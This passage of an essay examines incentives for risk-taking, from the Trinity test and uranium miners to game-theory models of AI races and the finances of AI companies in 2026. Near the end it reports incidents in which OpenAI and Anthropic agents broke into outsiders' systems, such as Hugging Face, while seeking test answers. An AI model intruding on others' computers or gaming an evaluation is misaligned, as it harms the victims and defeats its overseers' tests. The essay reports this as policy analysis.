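If Compton did set that limit, it implied, by the formula for society's risk threshold, that extinction would be about 333,000 times as bad as the project's success would be good. AI Impacts calculates that with 2.3 billion people alive, the limit meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths. If only those people count, a bomb that would save more than 7,000 lives on balance would have been worth the risk. If there could be ten trillion future people, the low end of one estimate AI Impacts cites, the expected loss rises to 30 million lives.

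AI Impacts concludes that a fairly small number of scientists and officials probably assessed the risk and decided what to do about it. The question reached Washington in a document, but officials there kept sending it back to the scientists. The public heard nothing about it until years later. The people building the bomb also judged it safe to test, and nobody from outside the project checked their work.

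### Fallout, uranium mines and late payments

While the physicists discussed the atmosphere, two Los Alamos doctors, James Nolan and Louis Hempelmann, worried about radioactive fallout. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dealing With Unknown Risks* (2021), they somewhat arbitrarily set the safe exposure at 5 roentgens, fifty times the official standard. When they warned of fallout, Groves asked Nolan whether he was some kind of propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. But Groves let them monitor the test and told the governor of New Mexico that an evacuation might be necessary.

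The army did not warn the people who lived nearby. After the test it told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. The cloud rose several times higher than expected, which thinned out the fallout, but parts of New Mexico were still heavily exposed. Hempelmann later said they had been "terribly lucky" because few people lived there. He also said the doctors could not have stopped the test by citing health risks. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes safety, security and international politics as competing priorities in the timing of the test. President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether he had a working bomb.

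During the war and for decades afterwards, men in the American West, many of them Navajo, mined uranium for the weapons programme. The mines were poorly ventilated, so the men breathed in radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer years later. Many did not learn of the danger until much later. Private companies ran most of the mines and the government bought the ore, but neither paid for the miners' illnesses at the time. When miners and people who lived downwind of the later Nevada nuclear tests sued in the 1980s, appeal courts held that the government was immune because the claims concerned its policy decisions.

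The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 offered $100,000 to uranium miners with certain diseases and $50,000 to people who had fallen ill after living downwind of the Nevada test site. It left out people who had lived downwind of the Trinity test in New Mexico. Congress let the programme lapse in 2024, then revived it in July 2025, raising the payment for people downwind to $100,000 and extending it to New Mexico. This was 80 years after Trinity, and many of the people exposed had died.

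Payments this late may give officials little reason to be more careful. Suppose that evacuating a person before the test cost $500 and spared them a one-in-twenty chance of an illness that would later entitle them to $100,000. If the government had to pay at once, evacuation would save it $5,000 on average, far more than the $500 cost. If it could pay 80 years later, it could cover each $100,000 by setting aside about $9,400 at 3% interest, so evacuation would save it only about $470, less than the cost. If officials thought there was only a one-in-four chance that Congress would ever pass such a law, the saving would fall to about $118.

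Even this exaggerates the incentive, because the officials who made the decision would have paid nothing themselves. The money comes from taxpayers, most of whom were not yet born at the time. A law passed after the harm can affect only later decisions, and only if officials expect their own budgets or careers to suffer. The payments are worth making because the government made people ill, but they are a poor way to prevent the next such harm.

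### A national gain and a worldwide risk

Even with profit removed, people still had private reasons to go ahead. Many workers came for good wages. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* draws on interviews to show what other rewards scientists found. John Wheeler, the leading physicist at Hanford, remembered a sense of adventure and compared the work to the first steamship or the first aeroplane. Robert Christy said he would have followed Oppenheimer more or less to the ends of the earth. These motives are not discreditable, but excitement and loyalty can push people past a sensible limit just as money can.

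The larger problem is that the project was public only from the American viewpoint. The United States had about 6% of the world's people in 1945. Suppose Americans would have received 80% of the gain from the bomb but only 6% of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe. Their share of the gain would have been about 13 times their share of the harm. If the right limit for humanity was a three in a million chance of catastrophe, a government that cared only about Americans would have accepted about 40 in a million. The 80% figure is only an illustration, and it was probably too high while Hitler was undefeated, since much of Europe also stood to gain from an Allied victory.

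The choice of viewpoint matters even more for the bomb's intended effects. American officials counted the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as part of the gain, because it might end the war. From humanity's viewpoint, the deaths there were a loss, whatever else the bombings achieved.

Scientists working on later weapons used both national and global viewpoints. Reines, in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, considered whether tests were feasible given their possible effect on American lives, well-being and property. Anderson (1949), in *Radioactive Contamination of the Atmosphere by Super Bombs*, estimated how many hydrogen bombs the earth's whole surface could tolerate. The United States held its largest tests in the Marshall Islands, which kept most of the local fallout away from Americans but exposed people who could not vote in American elections.

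Defenders of the wartime officials can say that the officials were acting for the public and had good reason to fear a German bomb. Roosevelt approved uranium research in 1939 because he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such a weapon, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). German physicists had led the field, and the refugees who had studied with them were among the most frightened. The government also could not have asked voters for permission without revealing the project to Germany. Preventing a greater danger can justify imposing a risk, and in 1942 this was a serious argument.

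But secrecy went further than that argument required. Roosevelt did not confide in Truman, his vice-president, who learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The need to hide the bomb from Germany can't explain why nobody warned New Mexico's ranchers about fallout in July, two months after Germany had surrendered.

The fear of a German bomb had by then disappeared too. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined only to deter Germany from using one. He left in late 1944, when it became clear that the Germans had given up. He was the only prominent scientist to leave before the bombings, though most of his colleagues did not learn how little the Germans had achieved until after the war. Others stayed but asked the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. Officials could still argue that the bomb might end the war with Japan, which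 was killing large numbers of people every week. This new justification needed its own comparison of gains and risks, but the project continued without one. Anyone planning a public AI project should expect the same temptation to continue after the original purpose has gone.

AI Impacts describes two later cases in which scientists considered whether their own research might cause a catastrophe. In one, a committee of biologists asked colleagues in 1974 to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might include deadly new germs. Researchers complied, although many doubted the danger. They were able to wait because they were not at war. A conference the next year, with journalists present, allowed most of the work to resume under strict rules but prohibited the most dangerous experiments. Paul Berg, who led the committee, later said they had overestimated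 the risks but had been sensible to be cautious without data.

In 1999 newspapers reported fears that a new particle collider on Long Island might destroy the earth, and the laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to examine them. A separate group at the European laboratory CERN put the risk below two in a hundred million and called this bound safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that the bound still allowed for 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would approve a collider certain to kill 120 people. He wanted experts with no stake in such an experiment to help agree on an acceptable risk well before it began. The Long Island laboratory published its assessment only about a year before the collider started running.

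## Why a loss that everyone shares does not stop a race

If an AI system killed everyone, the people who built it would die too, which would seem to give them the best possible reason to be careful. This is a serious objection to accusing AI developers of moral hazard. The rescued bank's shareholders, by contrast, keep their houses, and the Texas driller who abandons a well can live somewhere else.

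Developers do have a great deal to lose. But a developer's own death is a tiny part of the harm, and a developer who thinks a rival will go ahead anyway can't expect to avoid even that by stopping.

### What a 1% risk costs one person

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the average American produces in a year. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion.

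Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In his model, the best spending level to reduce the risk from AI averages 8.1% of output a year, even if he gives no weight to future generations. In about a third of his simulations, the best amount is zero because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

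A founder might expect to make $1 billion if her company's system works. At Jones's price, a 1% risk to her own life costs her $100,000, one ten-thousandth of that gain. The same risk costs other Americans a total of $34 trillion. She bears all of her own loss, but her share of the harm in the formula for the private risk threshold is still close to zero.

This comparison probably understates how much she has to lose, because $10 million is an average and economists' models place a higher value on rich people's lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows that the value of life rises with consumption, at a rate that depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. In one standard version of the model, well-being has a ceiling, and the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it. That person should accept a risk of death of up to 14% in return for unlimited wealth.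 Someone who already consumes a hundred times the average is so near the ceiling that they should accept a risk of only about 0.14%. In another version, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and the same rich person should accept a 30% risk for a further hundredfold increase in consumption.

If the ceiling is real, a billionaire who wanted only to buy more things would never accept a 1% risk. But founders may want other things, such as power, fame or a longer life. Jones finds that even large risks can be worth taking if AI makes people live longer, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. Fear of death therefore does not reliably restrain even someone who decides alone.

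### Families, reputations and strangers

Most executives also care about other people. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why this may not be enough. In one example, someone is deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model so far, and they think it has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. Removing a 1% risk is therefore worth less than a tenth of their career to them, and they would lose more than that by calling off the project.

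Customers can face a similar choice. AI Impacts imagines someone who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. This customer believes that paying AI systems gradually takes power away from humanity, but hires the AI lawyer to save money because one purchase makes so little difference. The danger may also be decades away, in which case people can enjoy the benefits for most of their lives.

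A defender of the executives can reply that they have children, reputations and consciences. Concern for family changes the calculation only modestly. If the founder cares about 25 relatives and friends as much as she cares about herself, a 1% risk to them and herself costs her $2.6 million. Strangers matter more because there are so many. If she values each stranger's life at a millionth of her own, eight billion strangers count for as much as 8,000 people like her, and the 1% risk costs her $800 million. If she values each at a hundred-thousandth, it costs her $8 billion, far more than she stands to gain.

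Even a faint concern for humanity could stop a founder who honestly added up everyone's losses. But a founder who counts strangers' losses should also count their possible gains, such as cures for their diseases, so altruism can make her bolder if she is optimistic. Concern for her reputation restrains her most when a disaster would leave survivors, since nobody would be left to blame her after an extinction.

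Altruism also restrains her only to the extent that her refusal would make people safer. If other companies would build much the same system, her refusal might reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.99%. Refusing is then worth $8 million to her instead of $800 million, so she again has far more to gain than to lose by going ahead.

### How the shared loss cancels out

David Tan, who works on finance, takes this reasoning to its limit in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his race to AGI, a failed deployment by the leader ruins the follower too. Their expected payoffs are:

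- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, S is the follower's share of it, and π is the chance that deployment is safe. D is each developer's loss if deployment is unsafe, and I is the investment only the leader has to make.

Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives (1 − 2S)πV − I. The two ruin terms have cancelled, so leading is better than following whenever

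V > I / ((1 − 2S)π),

however terrible the ruin would be.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the chance of safety is 90%, the investment is 1 and each developer would lose 100 in the event of ruin. Leading then gives a higher payoff than following if the prize is worth more than 1.1. But the leader's own payoff is positive only if the prize is worth more than 12.2, which is also the minimum a developer with no rival would accept. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

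With a prize of 5, for example, the leader can expect to lose 6.5 and the follower 10. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would do 3.5 better by leading than by following. If the loss from ruin were 1,000 instead of 100, the leader would expect to lose 96.5 and the follower 100, which is still a difference of 3.5. The suicide region would then extend up to a prize of 112, because the larger loss makes deployment worse for both without reducing the incentive to lead.

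Lowering the chance of safety also has surprisingly little effect. When that chance is 50%, leading beats following for any prize above 2. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster, which many people hope would serve as a warning, wouldn't stop a race if it only convinced developers that ruin would be worse than they had thought.

Nuclear deterrence works differently in his model. A country that launches a first strike risks retaliation, while a country that waits survives as long as its enemy also waits. The loss from ruin therefore counts only against striking. With the numbers above, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 12.2, and this minimum would rise as the weapons became more destructive. Biological weapons may be another example. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions an argument that countries have seldom used them partly because the germs are likely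 to infect the user. A country can avoid infecting itself by not releasing them. Danger to oneself deters people when they can avoid it by holding back, which is not possible in Tan's race.

### A penalty on the leader alone

A loss that only the leader suffers doesn't cancel. If a regulator makes the leader pay a penalty P when deployment goes wrong, and the winner still takes everything, leading beats following only if

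V > (I + (1 − π)P) / π.

With the same numbers as before, a penalty of 100 raises the minimum prize from 1.1 to 12.2, so the leader no longer deploys at an expected loss. A penalty of 200 raises it to 23.3, which is the minimum for a planner who cares about both developers. Tan concludes that the right penalty is twice D.

Nobody could pay or collect such a penalty after an extinction. Tan therefore suggests making the developer put up money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. His equation doesn't quite match this proposal, because it includes the penalty only when deployment fails. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 20 would have the same effect as a penalty of 200 that applied one time in ten.

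Even the larger figure includes only the two developers' losses. If 98 bystanders would each lose 100 as well, deployment would be worthwhile for everyone together only if the prize were worth more than about 1,100. The bystanders' losses did not cancel out of the developers' decisions, because neither developer had counted them.

### When the loss does not cancel

The ruin terms cancel exactly only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that a developer thinks that if it holds back, there is some chance that nobody will deploy, in which case nobody gains or loses anything. With a prize of 5 and a ruin of 100, leading still means an expected loss of 6.5. Holding back means an expected loss of 10 times the chance that the rival deploys. The developer should therefore lead only if that chance is above 65%. With a ruin of 1,000, the chance has to be above 96.5%, and with a ruin of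 10,000, above 99.65%.

So the size of the catastrophe matters to a developer who has any doubt that the rival will deploy. The worse it would be, the surer the developer needs to be, before deploying, that somebody else will cause it anyway. A developer with one cautious rival can rarely be that sure. But with five rivals, each with an independent 50% chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is about 97%.

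Tan also assumes that the danger is the same no matter who deploys. Yet in his model, safety improves with research time, so a developer who holds back might make the world safer if the rival is further behind. If the rival's later deployment had a 95% chance of being safe, a developer who followed would lose only 5 on average, which is better than leading.

Developers more often assume the opposite, that their rivals are less careful than they are. If a developer believes that its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%, it would expect to lose 15 by following and only 11 by leading. It would then prefer to lead even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls the difference in expected ruin the "saviour premium", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Two developers can each believe this about the other, though they can't both be right. Tan cites Dario Amodei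 of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as people who have justified racing by arguing that someone worse might win.

The minimum prize that makes leading better than following also depends on the follower's share. It rises from 1.1 to 2.2 if the follower gets a quarter of the prize, and to 5.6 if the follower gets 40%. If the two share equally, no prize is large enough. A company that can copy its rival's work within a few months may get closer to an equal share than to nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what a country gains by winning.

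However, Tan's formula may understate the follower's loss. He describes a follower that loses its sovereignty, but when S is zero, the formula gives a surviving follower a payoff of zero rather than a loss. If being dominated by the winner meant a loss of 10, following would bring an average loss of 19, and leading would be better even without any prize. Fear may therefore drive a race between countries more than greed does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

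### What happens when more firms join

In Tan's model, developers choose only when to deploy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose how carefully to build. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

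If the same total resources are spread among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. One likely reason is that a firm gets no benefit from its safety spending if another firm builds AGI first. With two equal firms, each can expect its safety work to matter half the time, and with ten, only a tenth of the time.

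Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

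In a simple example, five equal firms race to achieve AGI. Whichever firm wins, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a prize of 50. The winner's expected gain is therefore 30 and its expected loss is 40, so it loses 10 on average. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on loses 40 on average. If it stays in, its one in five chance of winning reduces its expected loss to 34. It will therefore keep racing as long as doing so costs it less than 6.

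When every firm has more to spend, AGI always arrives sooner. The extra resources lower the chance of catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raise it if there are more. When there are only a few firms, they may spend some of the extra resources on making their systems safer, so limiting their resources could do harm.

The model might also explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that slowed every firm would let each be more careful without falling behind. But executives might also call for regulation simply to look responsible, so their calls are weak evidence for the model.

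*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may deploy too early when being first is an advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But they may also wait too long, because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves. A firm can learn this way only if it survives the rival's mistakes. Competition might therefore make firms too slow to release products that could fail in ordinary ways and too quick to release one that could kill everyone.

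### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Some analysts think it may be closer to a coordination game, in which each side would rather hold back if it can trust the other to do the same. The difference matters for agreements, because both sides have a reason to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a coordination game each side mainly needs to know that the other is keeping its word.

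*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that it could be either. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and rushing. A country is more likely to win if it rushes and the other does not, but if either rushes, both bear a shared loss. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a country that holds back while its rival rushes has a 25% chance of winning. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

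| Shared cost | Both hold back | It rushes alone | It holds back alone | Both rush |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 60 | 30 | −10 | 10 |

With a shared cost of 10, each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up with 50 each instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 50, a country whose rival holds back would see its payoff drop from 60 to 30 if it rushed. The dividing line is a shared cost of 20, which is how much a country gains by rushing alone before the cost is subtracted.

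A country whose rival is already rushing gains 20 by rushing too, however large the shared loss. Tan's cancellation applies here, but only in the two columns where the rival rushes. If the rival holds back, the country suffers the shared loss only if it rushes, so the loss can still deter it.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues study the choice countries face before a race begins, while he studies a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will keep going. That is a fair description of the difference, but by his own numbers, much depends on that assumption. With a prize of 5, a developer sure that its rival would never deploy would hold back, because it would get 0 by holding back and −6.5 by deploying. When the chance of safety is 90% and the loss from ruin is 100, the game changes with the size of the prize.

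| Prize | Best choice if the rival never deploys | Best choice if the rival will deploy | Kind of game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.1 | Hold back | Hold back | No race |
| 1.1 to 12.2 | Hold back | Race | Coordination game |
| 12.2 to 23.3 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 23.3 | Race | Race | Racing pays for the two developers together |

Two developers could therefore most easily keep an agreement in the suicide region, if each could check on the other. A worse catastrophe widens this region. Once developers expect each other to race, greater fear of ruin does not slow them down, but it could help keep them from starting. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly suggests that accounting for accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

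Trust may become harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. With the shared loss of 10 from the table, a country that rushes alone in the round when AGI arrives gets 10 more than if it had held back. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will hold back as long as doing so earns it at least about 1.1 more per round than rushing would before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50%, holding back has to earn it 10 more per round.

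Holding back may not earn a country more, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell. But if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, two countries that can punish each other can still both hold back, as long as both earn more that way than when both rush. Neither wants to provoke the other into rushing permanently. This works only if they can detect cheating.

*Against racing to AGI* also argues, against the prisoner's dilemma view, that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, a country can't treat its rival's behaviour as fixed when it decides what to do. An American official who says that China will build AGI anyway may be right, but perhaps partly because Chinese officials are hearing the same thing about America.

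All these models simplify a great deal. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume that both countries agree about the danger and would suffer equally from it. But a government that thought the shared loss was 10 would be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival thought the loss was 50 and was willing to hold back.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

A harmful deployment can happen even if nobody is racing and everyone means well. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each take the same action alone, and each acts on an honest estimate of whether it would do good, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens.

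Suppose releasing a system would do more harm than good, by a margin of 10. Several developers could release it, and each makes an honest estimate of its value with a typical error of 10 (one standard deviation). A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be beneficial. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The risk rises with the number of developers even if none of them becomes more careless or selfish.

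Tan also uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for a developer who hurries because it fears a less careful rival. The two problems can look alike from outside, but their causes differ. A developer who fears a rival may know deployment is a bad bet and go ahead because following the rival would be worse. A developer affected by the unilateralist's curse thinks deployment is a good idea and would go ahead even without a rival.

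They also need different remedies. A guarantee that nobody else will deploy could stop the fearful developer but not the optimist. A penalty for failure would also have little effect on the optimist, just as full liability did not persuade the overconfident factory owner to buy a better valve. It would help more if the developers agreed to respect one another's judgement. If the five in the example released the system only when at least three of them thought it beneficial, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58% to about 3%. But the developers' errors may not be independent. If they all trained at the same universities and believe the same theory about why AI will be safe, a vote will not protect against errors they share.

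Optimism may explain more of the behaviour of real AI companies than strategy does. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It describes the game-theoretic explanation as partly true and quotes Musk, who said in June 2025 that he had been reluctant to work on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him. Given the choice to be "a spectator or a participant", he preferred to participate.

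But If Anyone Builds It argues that other causes matter more. Engineers have often harmed themselves with inventions they believed in. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier, for example, died in 1930 when his own engine exploded. AI researchers have also become used to levels of risk that other engineers would not accept. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, whereas bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

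The site also suggests, as an admitted guess, that some executives repeat the arguments about extinction without really believing that they and their families might die. Its authors are so sure of disaster that they would probably find almost any AI executive too optimistic. If the guess is right, the "developers die too" objection fails for a simpler reason than any in Tan's equations, because executives who don't expect to die won't be deterred by the risk.

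## Who gains and who pays in AI development today

AI executives who don't expect their work to kill them still stand to gain or lose a great deal of money. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first leading AI developer with publicly traded shares. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each. At that price, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders had stakes worth nearly $150 billion, according to *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026).

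### Who receives the gains

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. About $17 billion of it came in the third quarter. OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two companies count revenue differently, so the comparison is rough.

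Much of this money goes to suppliers. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating costs on computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Companies that make chips or rent out computers can therefore profit whichever developer wins the race. Several of them, including Nvidia and Google, also own part of Anthropic.

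Most users of AI pay nothing for it. OpenAI has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If each of the more than one billion others would pay $5 a month to keep it, together they gain about $65 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's current annual rate of revenue. The $5 is only a guess, and free users give up some attention now that OpenAI sells advertising. Still, the calculation fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only a small part of the value they create.

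Investors are paying for some of the users' gain. In the third quarter, OpenAI spent about $2 for every $1 it took in, for an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Some of that spending went toward developing future models, but users may get a worse deal once investors want their money back.

Anthropic's founders mainly decide how much risk the company takes. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which draws on the company's stock-market filing, a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares the company issues. They own about 10% of the company, so they take about 10% of both the shareholders' gains and the shareholders' losses. For shareholders' money, *a* equals *b*, which gives the founders good reason to be as careful as other investors would want, but not where a loss falls on people who own no shares.

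### Who would lose if the investment failed

Shareholders would lose first. Within a week of the listing, Anthropic's shares had fallen to about $80.50, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* (2026). Anyone who had bought at the opening price of $111.50 was down 28%. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports that the price had reached a record $126 by December 4. These buyers chose to risk their own money, and the company had given them a long list of warnings.

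Suppliers and lenders come next. Veja's *Ações da Anthropic acumulam queda de 15,7% desde a estreia* reports that Anthropic has promised to buy or lease about $900 billion of infrastructure, mostly computing. About $70 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, roughly what Anthropic would take in if its revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter. After that, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would need money from elsewhere to cover the shortfall and all its other costs.

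At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines, excluding the proceeds of the share sale. Some of the contracts also allow cancellation under certain conditions. But if the money ran out, suppliers could collect only what Anthropic was able to pay, even under contracts with no cancellation clause. A supplier that had borrowed to build data centres for Anthropic might then default on its own loans.

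Many people who never chose to invest in AI would lose as well. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, calculates in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that eight technology companies made up 36% of the S&P 500 share index in March 2026. All eight develop AI, supply it or build it into their products. A pension fund with half its money in that index would have 18% in those companies and would lose 9% of its assets if their shares fell by half. Anthropic joins another index, the Nasdaq 100, on December 21, and funds that track it will then have to buy Anthropic's shares.

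Electricity customers could lose money even if they own no shares, directly or through a pension. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on power lines and generators for a data centre that soon closes. If the regulator lets the utility recover the cost from a million households over twenty years, each would pay $50 a year before interest. A contract would protect those households if it made the data centre's owner pay for reserved power even when it used none, but only while the owner is solvent.

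### The argument over a bailout

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, and withdrew the remark after a public outcry. Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, but weeks later he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "we can't afford to go backwards". The Open Markets Institute reads Friar's and Sacks's remarks as early hints that the industry will want a rescue.

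A guarantee would be worth a lot to an AI company even if the government never had to pay out. For the bank described earlier, an 80% chance of rescue cut the cost of borrowing from 11% to 2%. The same reduction on $100 billion of debt would save an AI company about $9 billion a year, and taxpayers would carry the risk without compensation.

The Open Markets Institute opposes a bailout of the AI industry. It argues that the industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, that a technology company's collapse would not spread the way a bank's does, and that the government could deal with the damage better in other ways. It also warns against less visible rescues, such as relief from taxes or legal obligations.

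The second reason seems the strongest. A bank can collapse in days if its depositors all want their money at once, and its collapse can frighten depositors at other banks. A failed AI company's chips, data centres and models would still exist, and a buyer could keep running them. The government could therefore protect the technology without protecting the shareholders. AI's strategic importance is hard to deny when governments compete over it, but that doesn't mean its current owners should be protected from losses.

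The Institute's account of the industry's finances has become outdated faster. It described revenues as tiny compared with spending, with no profits in sight. Since then, Anthropic's revenue has grown about thirteenfold in a year, and its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million. Anthropic reported a loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72 billion of that came from accounting rules, which count a rise in the value of the notes it had sold to investors as a loss.

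Private investors would probably bear most of the loss if the boom ended. They supplied most of the money, and lenders seem to be charging for the risk. Thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, which the company would repay only after its other debts, at around 8.5%. Lenders who were sure of a rescue would accept much less. The main doubt is whether politicians would rescue the companies anyway. The Institute notes that about 60% of Americans own shares and that a crash would hurt more people directly than ever before. This is a reason to help those people instead of the companies, but in a crisis politicians may find it quicker to help the companies.

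### When AI agents enter other people's systems

Since July 2026, AI companies have disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, entered outsiders' computers. The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents broke in while looking for answers to a test, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Hugging Face had no part in the test, which OpenAI was running.

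The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone had publicly identified the intruder. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and said so the next day. Anthropic was slower; at the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Other agents entered or probed government websites.

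It is much less clear who paid. The victim of a break-in normally bears the first costs, because its own staff have to find the intruder, fix the weakness and warn customers. It can recover the money only by agreement or by suing. The developers could probably pay the sums in these cases easily, so victims may find it harder to learn who owes them the money. A developer that investigates its own agents and publishes the result gives victims that information and exposes itself to their claims.

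People with a clear legal claim have made developers pay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover. Anthropic has also promised some business partners unlimited compensation for certain losses, but has made no such promise to strangers whose computers its agents enter.

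Some of the harm from an accident falls on rival developers. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless company therefore bears only part of the damage its mistake does to the industry's reputation, and careful companies can suffer too.

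### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people chat with customised AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in late 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems. Early that year, the company and Google had agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who said their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using Character.AI's chatbots. Several states have also sued the company, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

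Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports from court papers that Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and put its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each. The company hoped to settle all the legal claims against it together in the bankruptcy. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its technology, which would cover a little over two months of losses.

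These losses came mainly from computing and salaries, so the company might have failed even without lawsuits. If it goes bankrupt, claimants can still recover part of what they are owed. For example, if it owes $90 million and its assets sell for $60 million, a family with a $1 million claim receives about $667,000 when all creditors rank equally. If secured lenders take the first $40 million, the family receives $400,000. Families whose settlements include Google are safer, because Google can pay.

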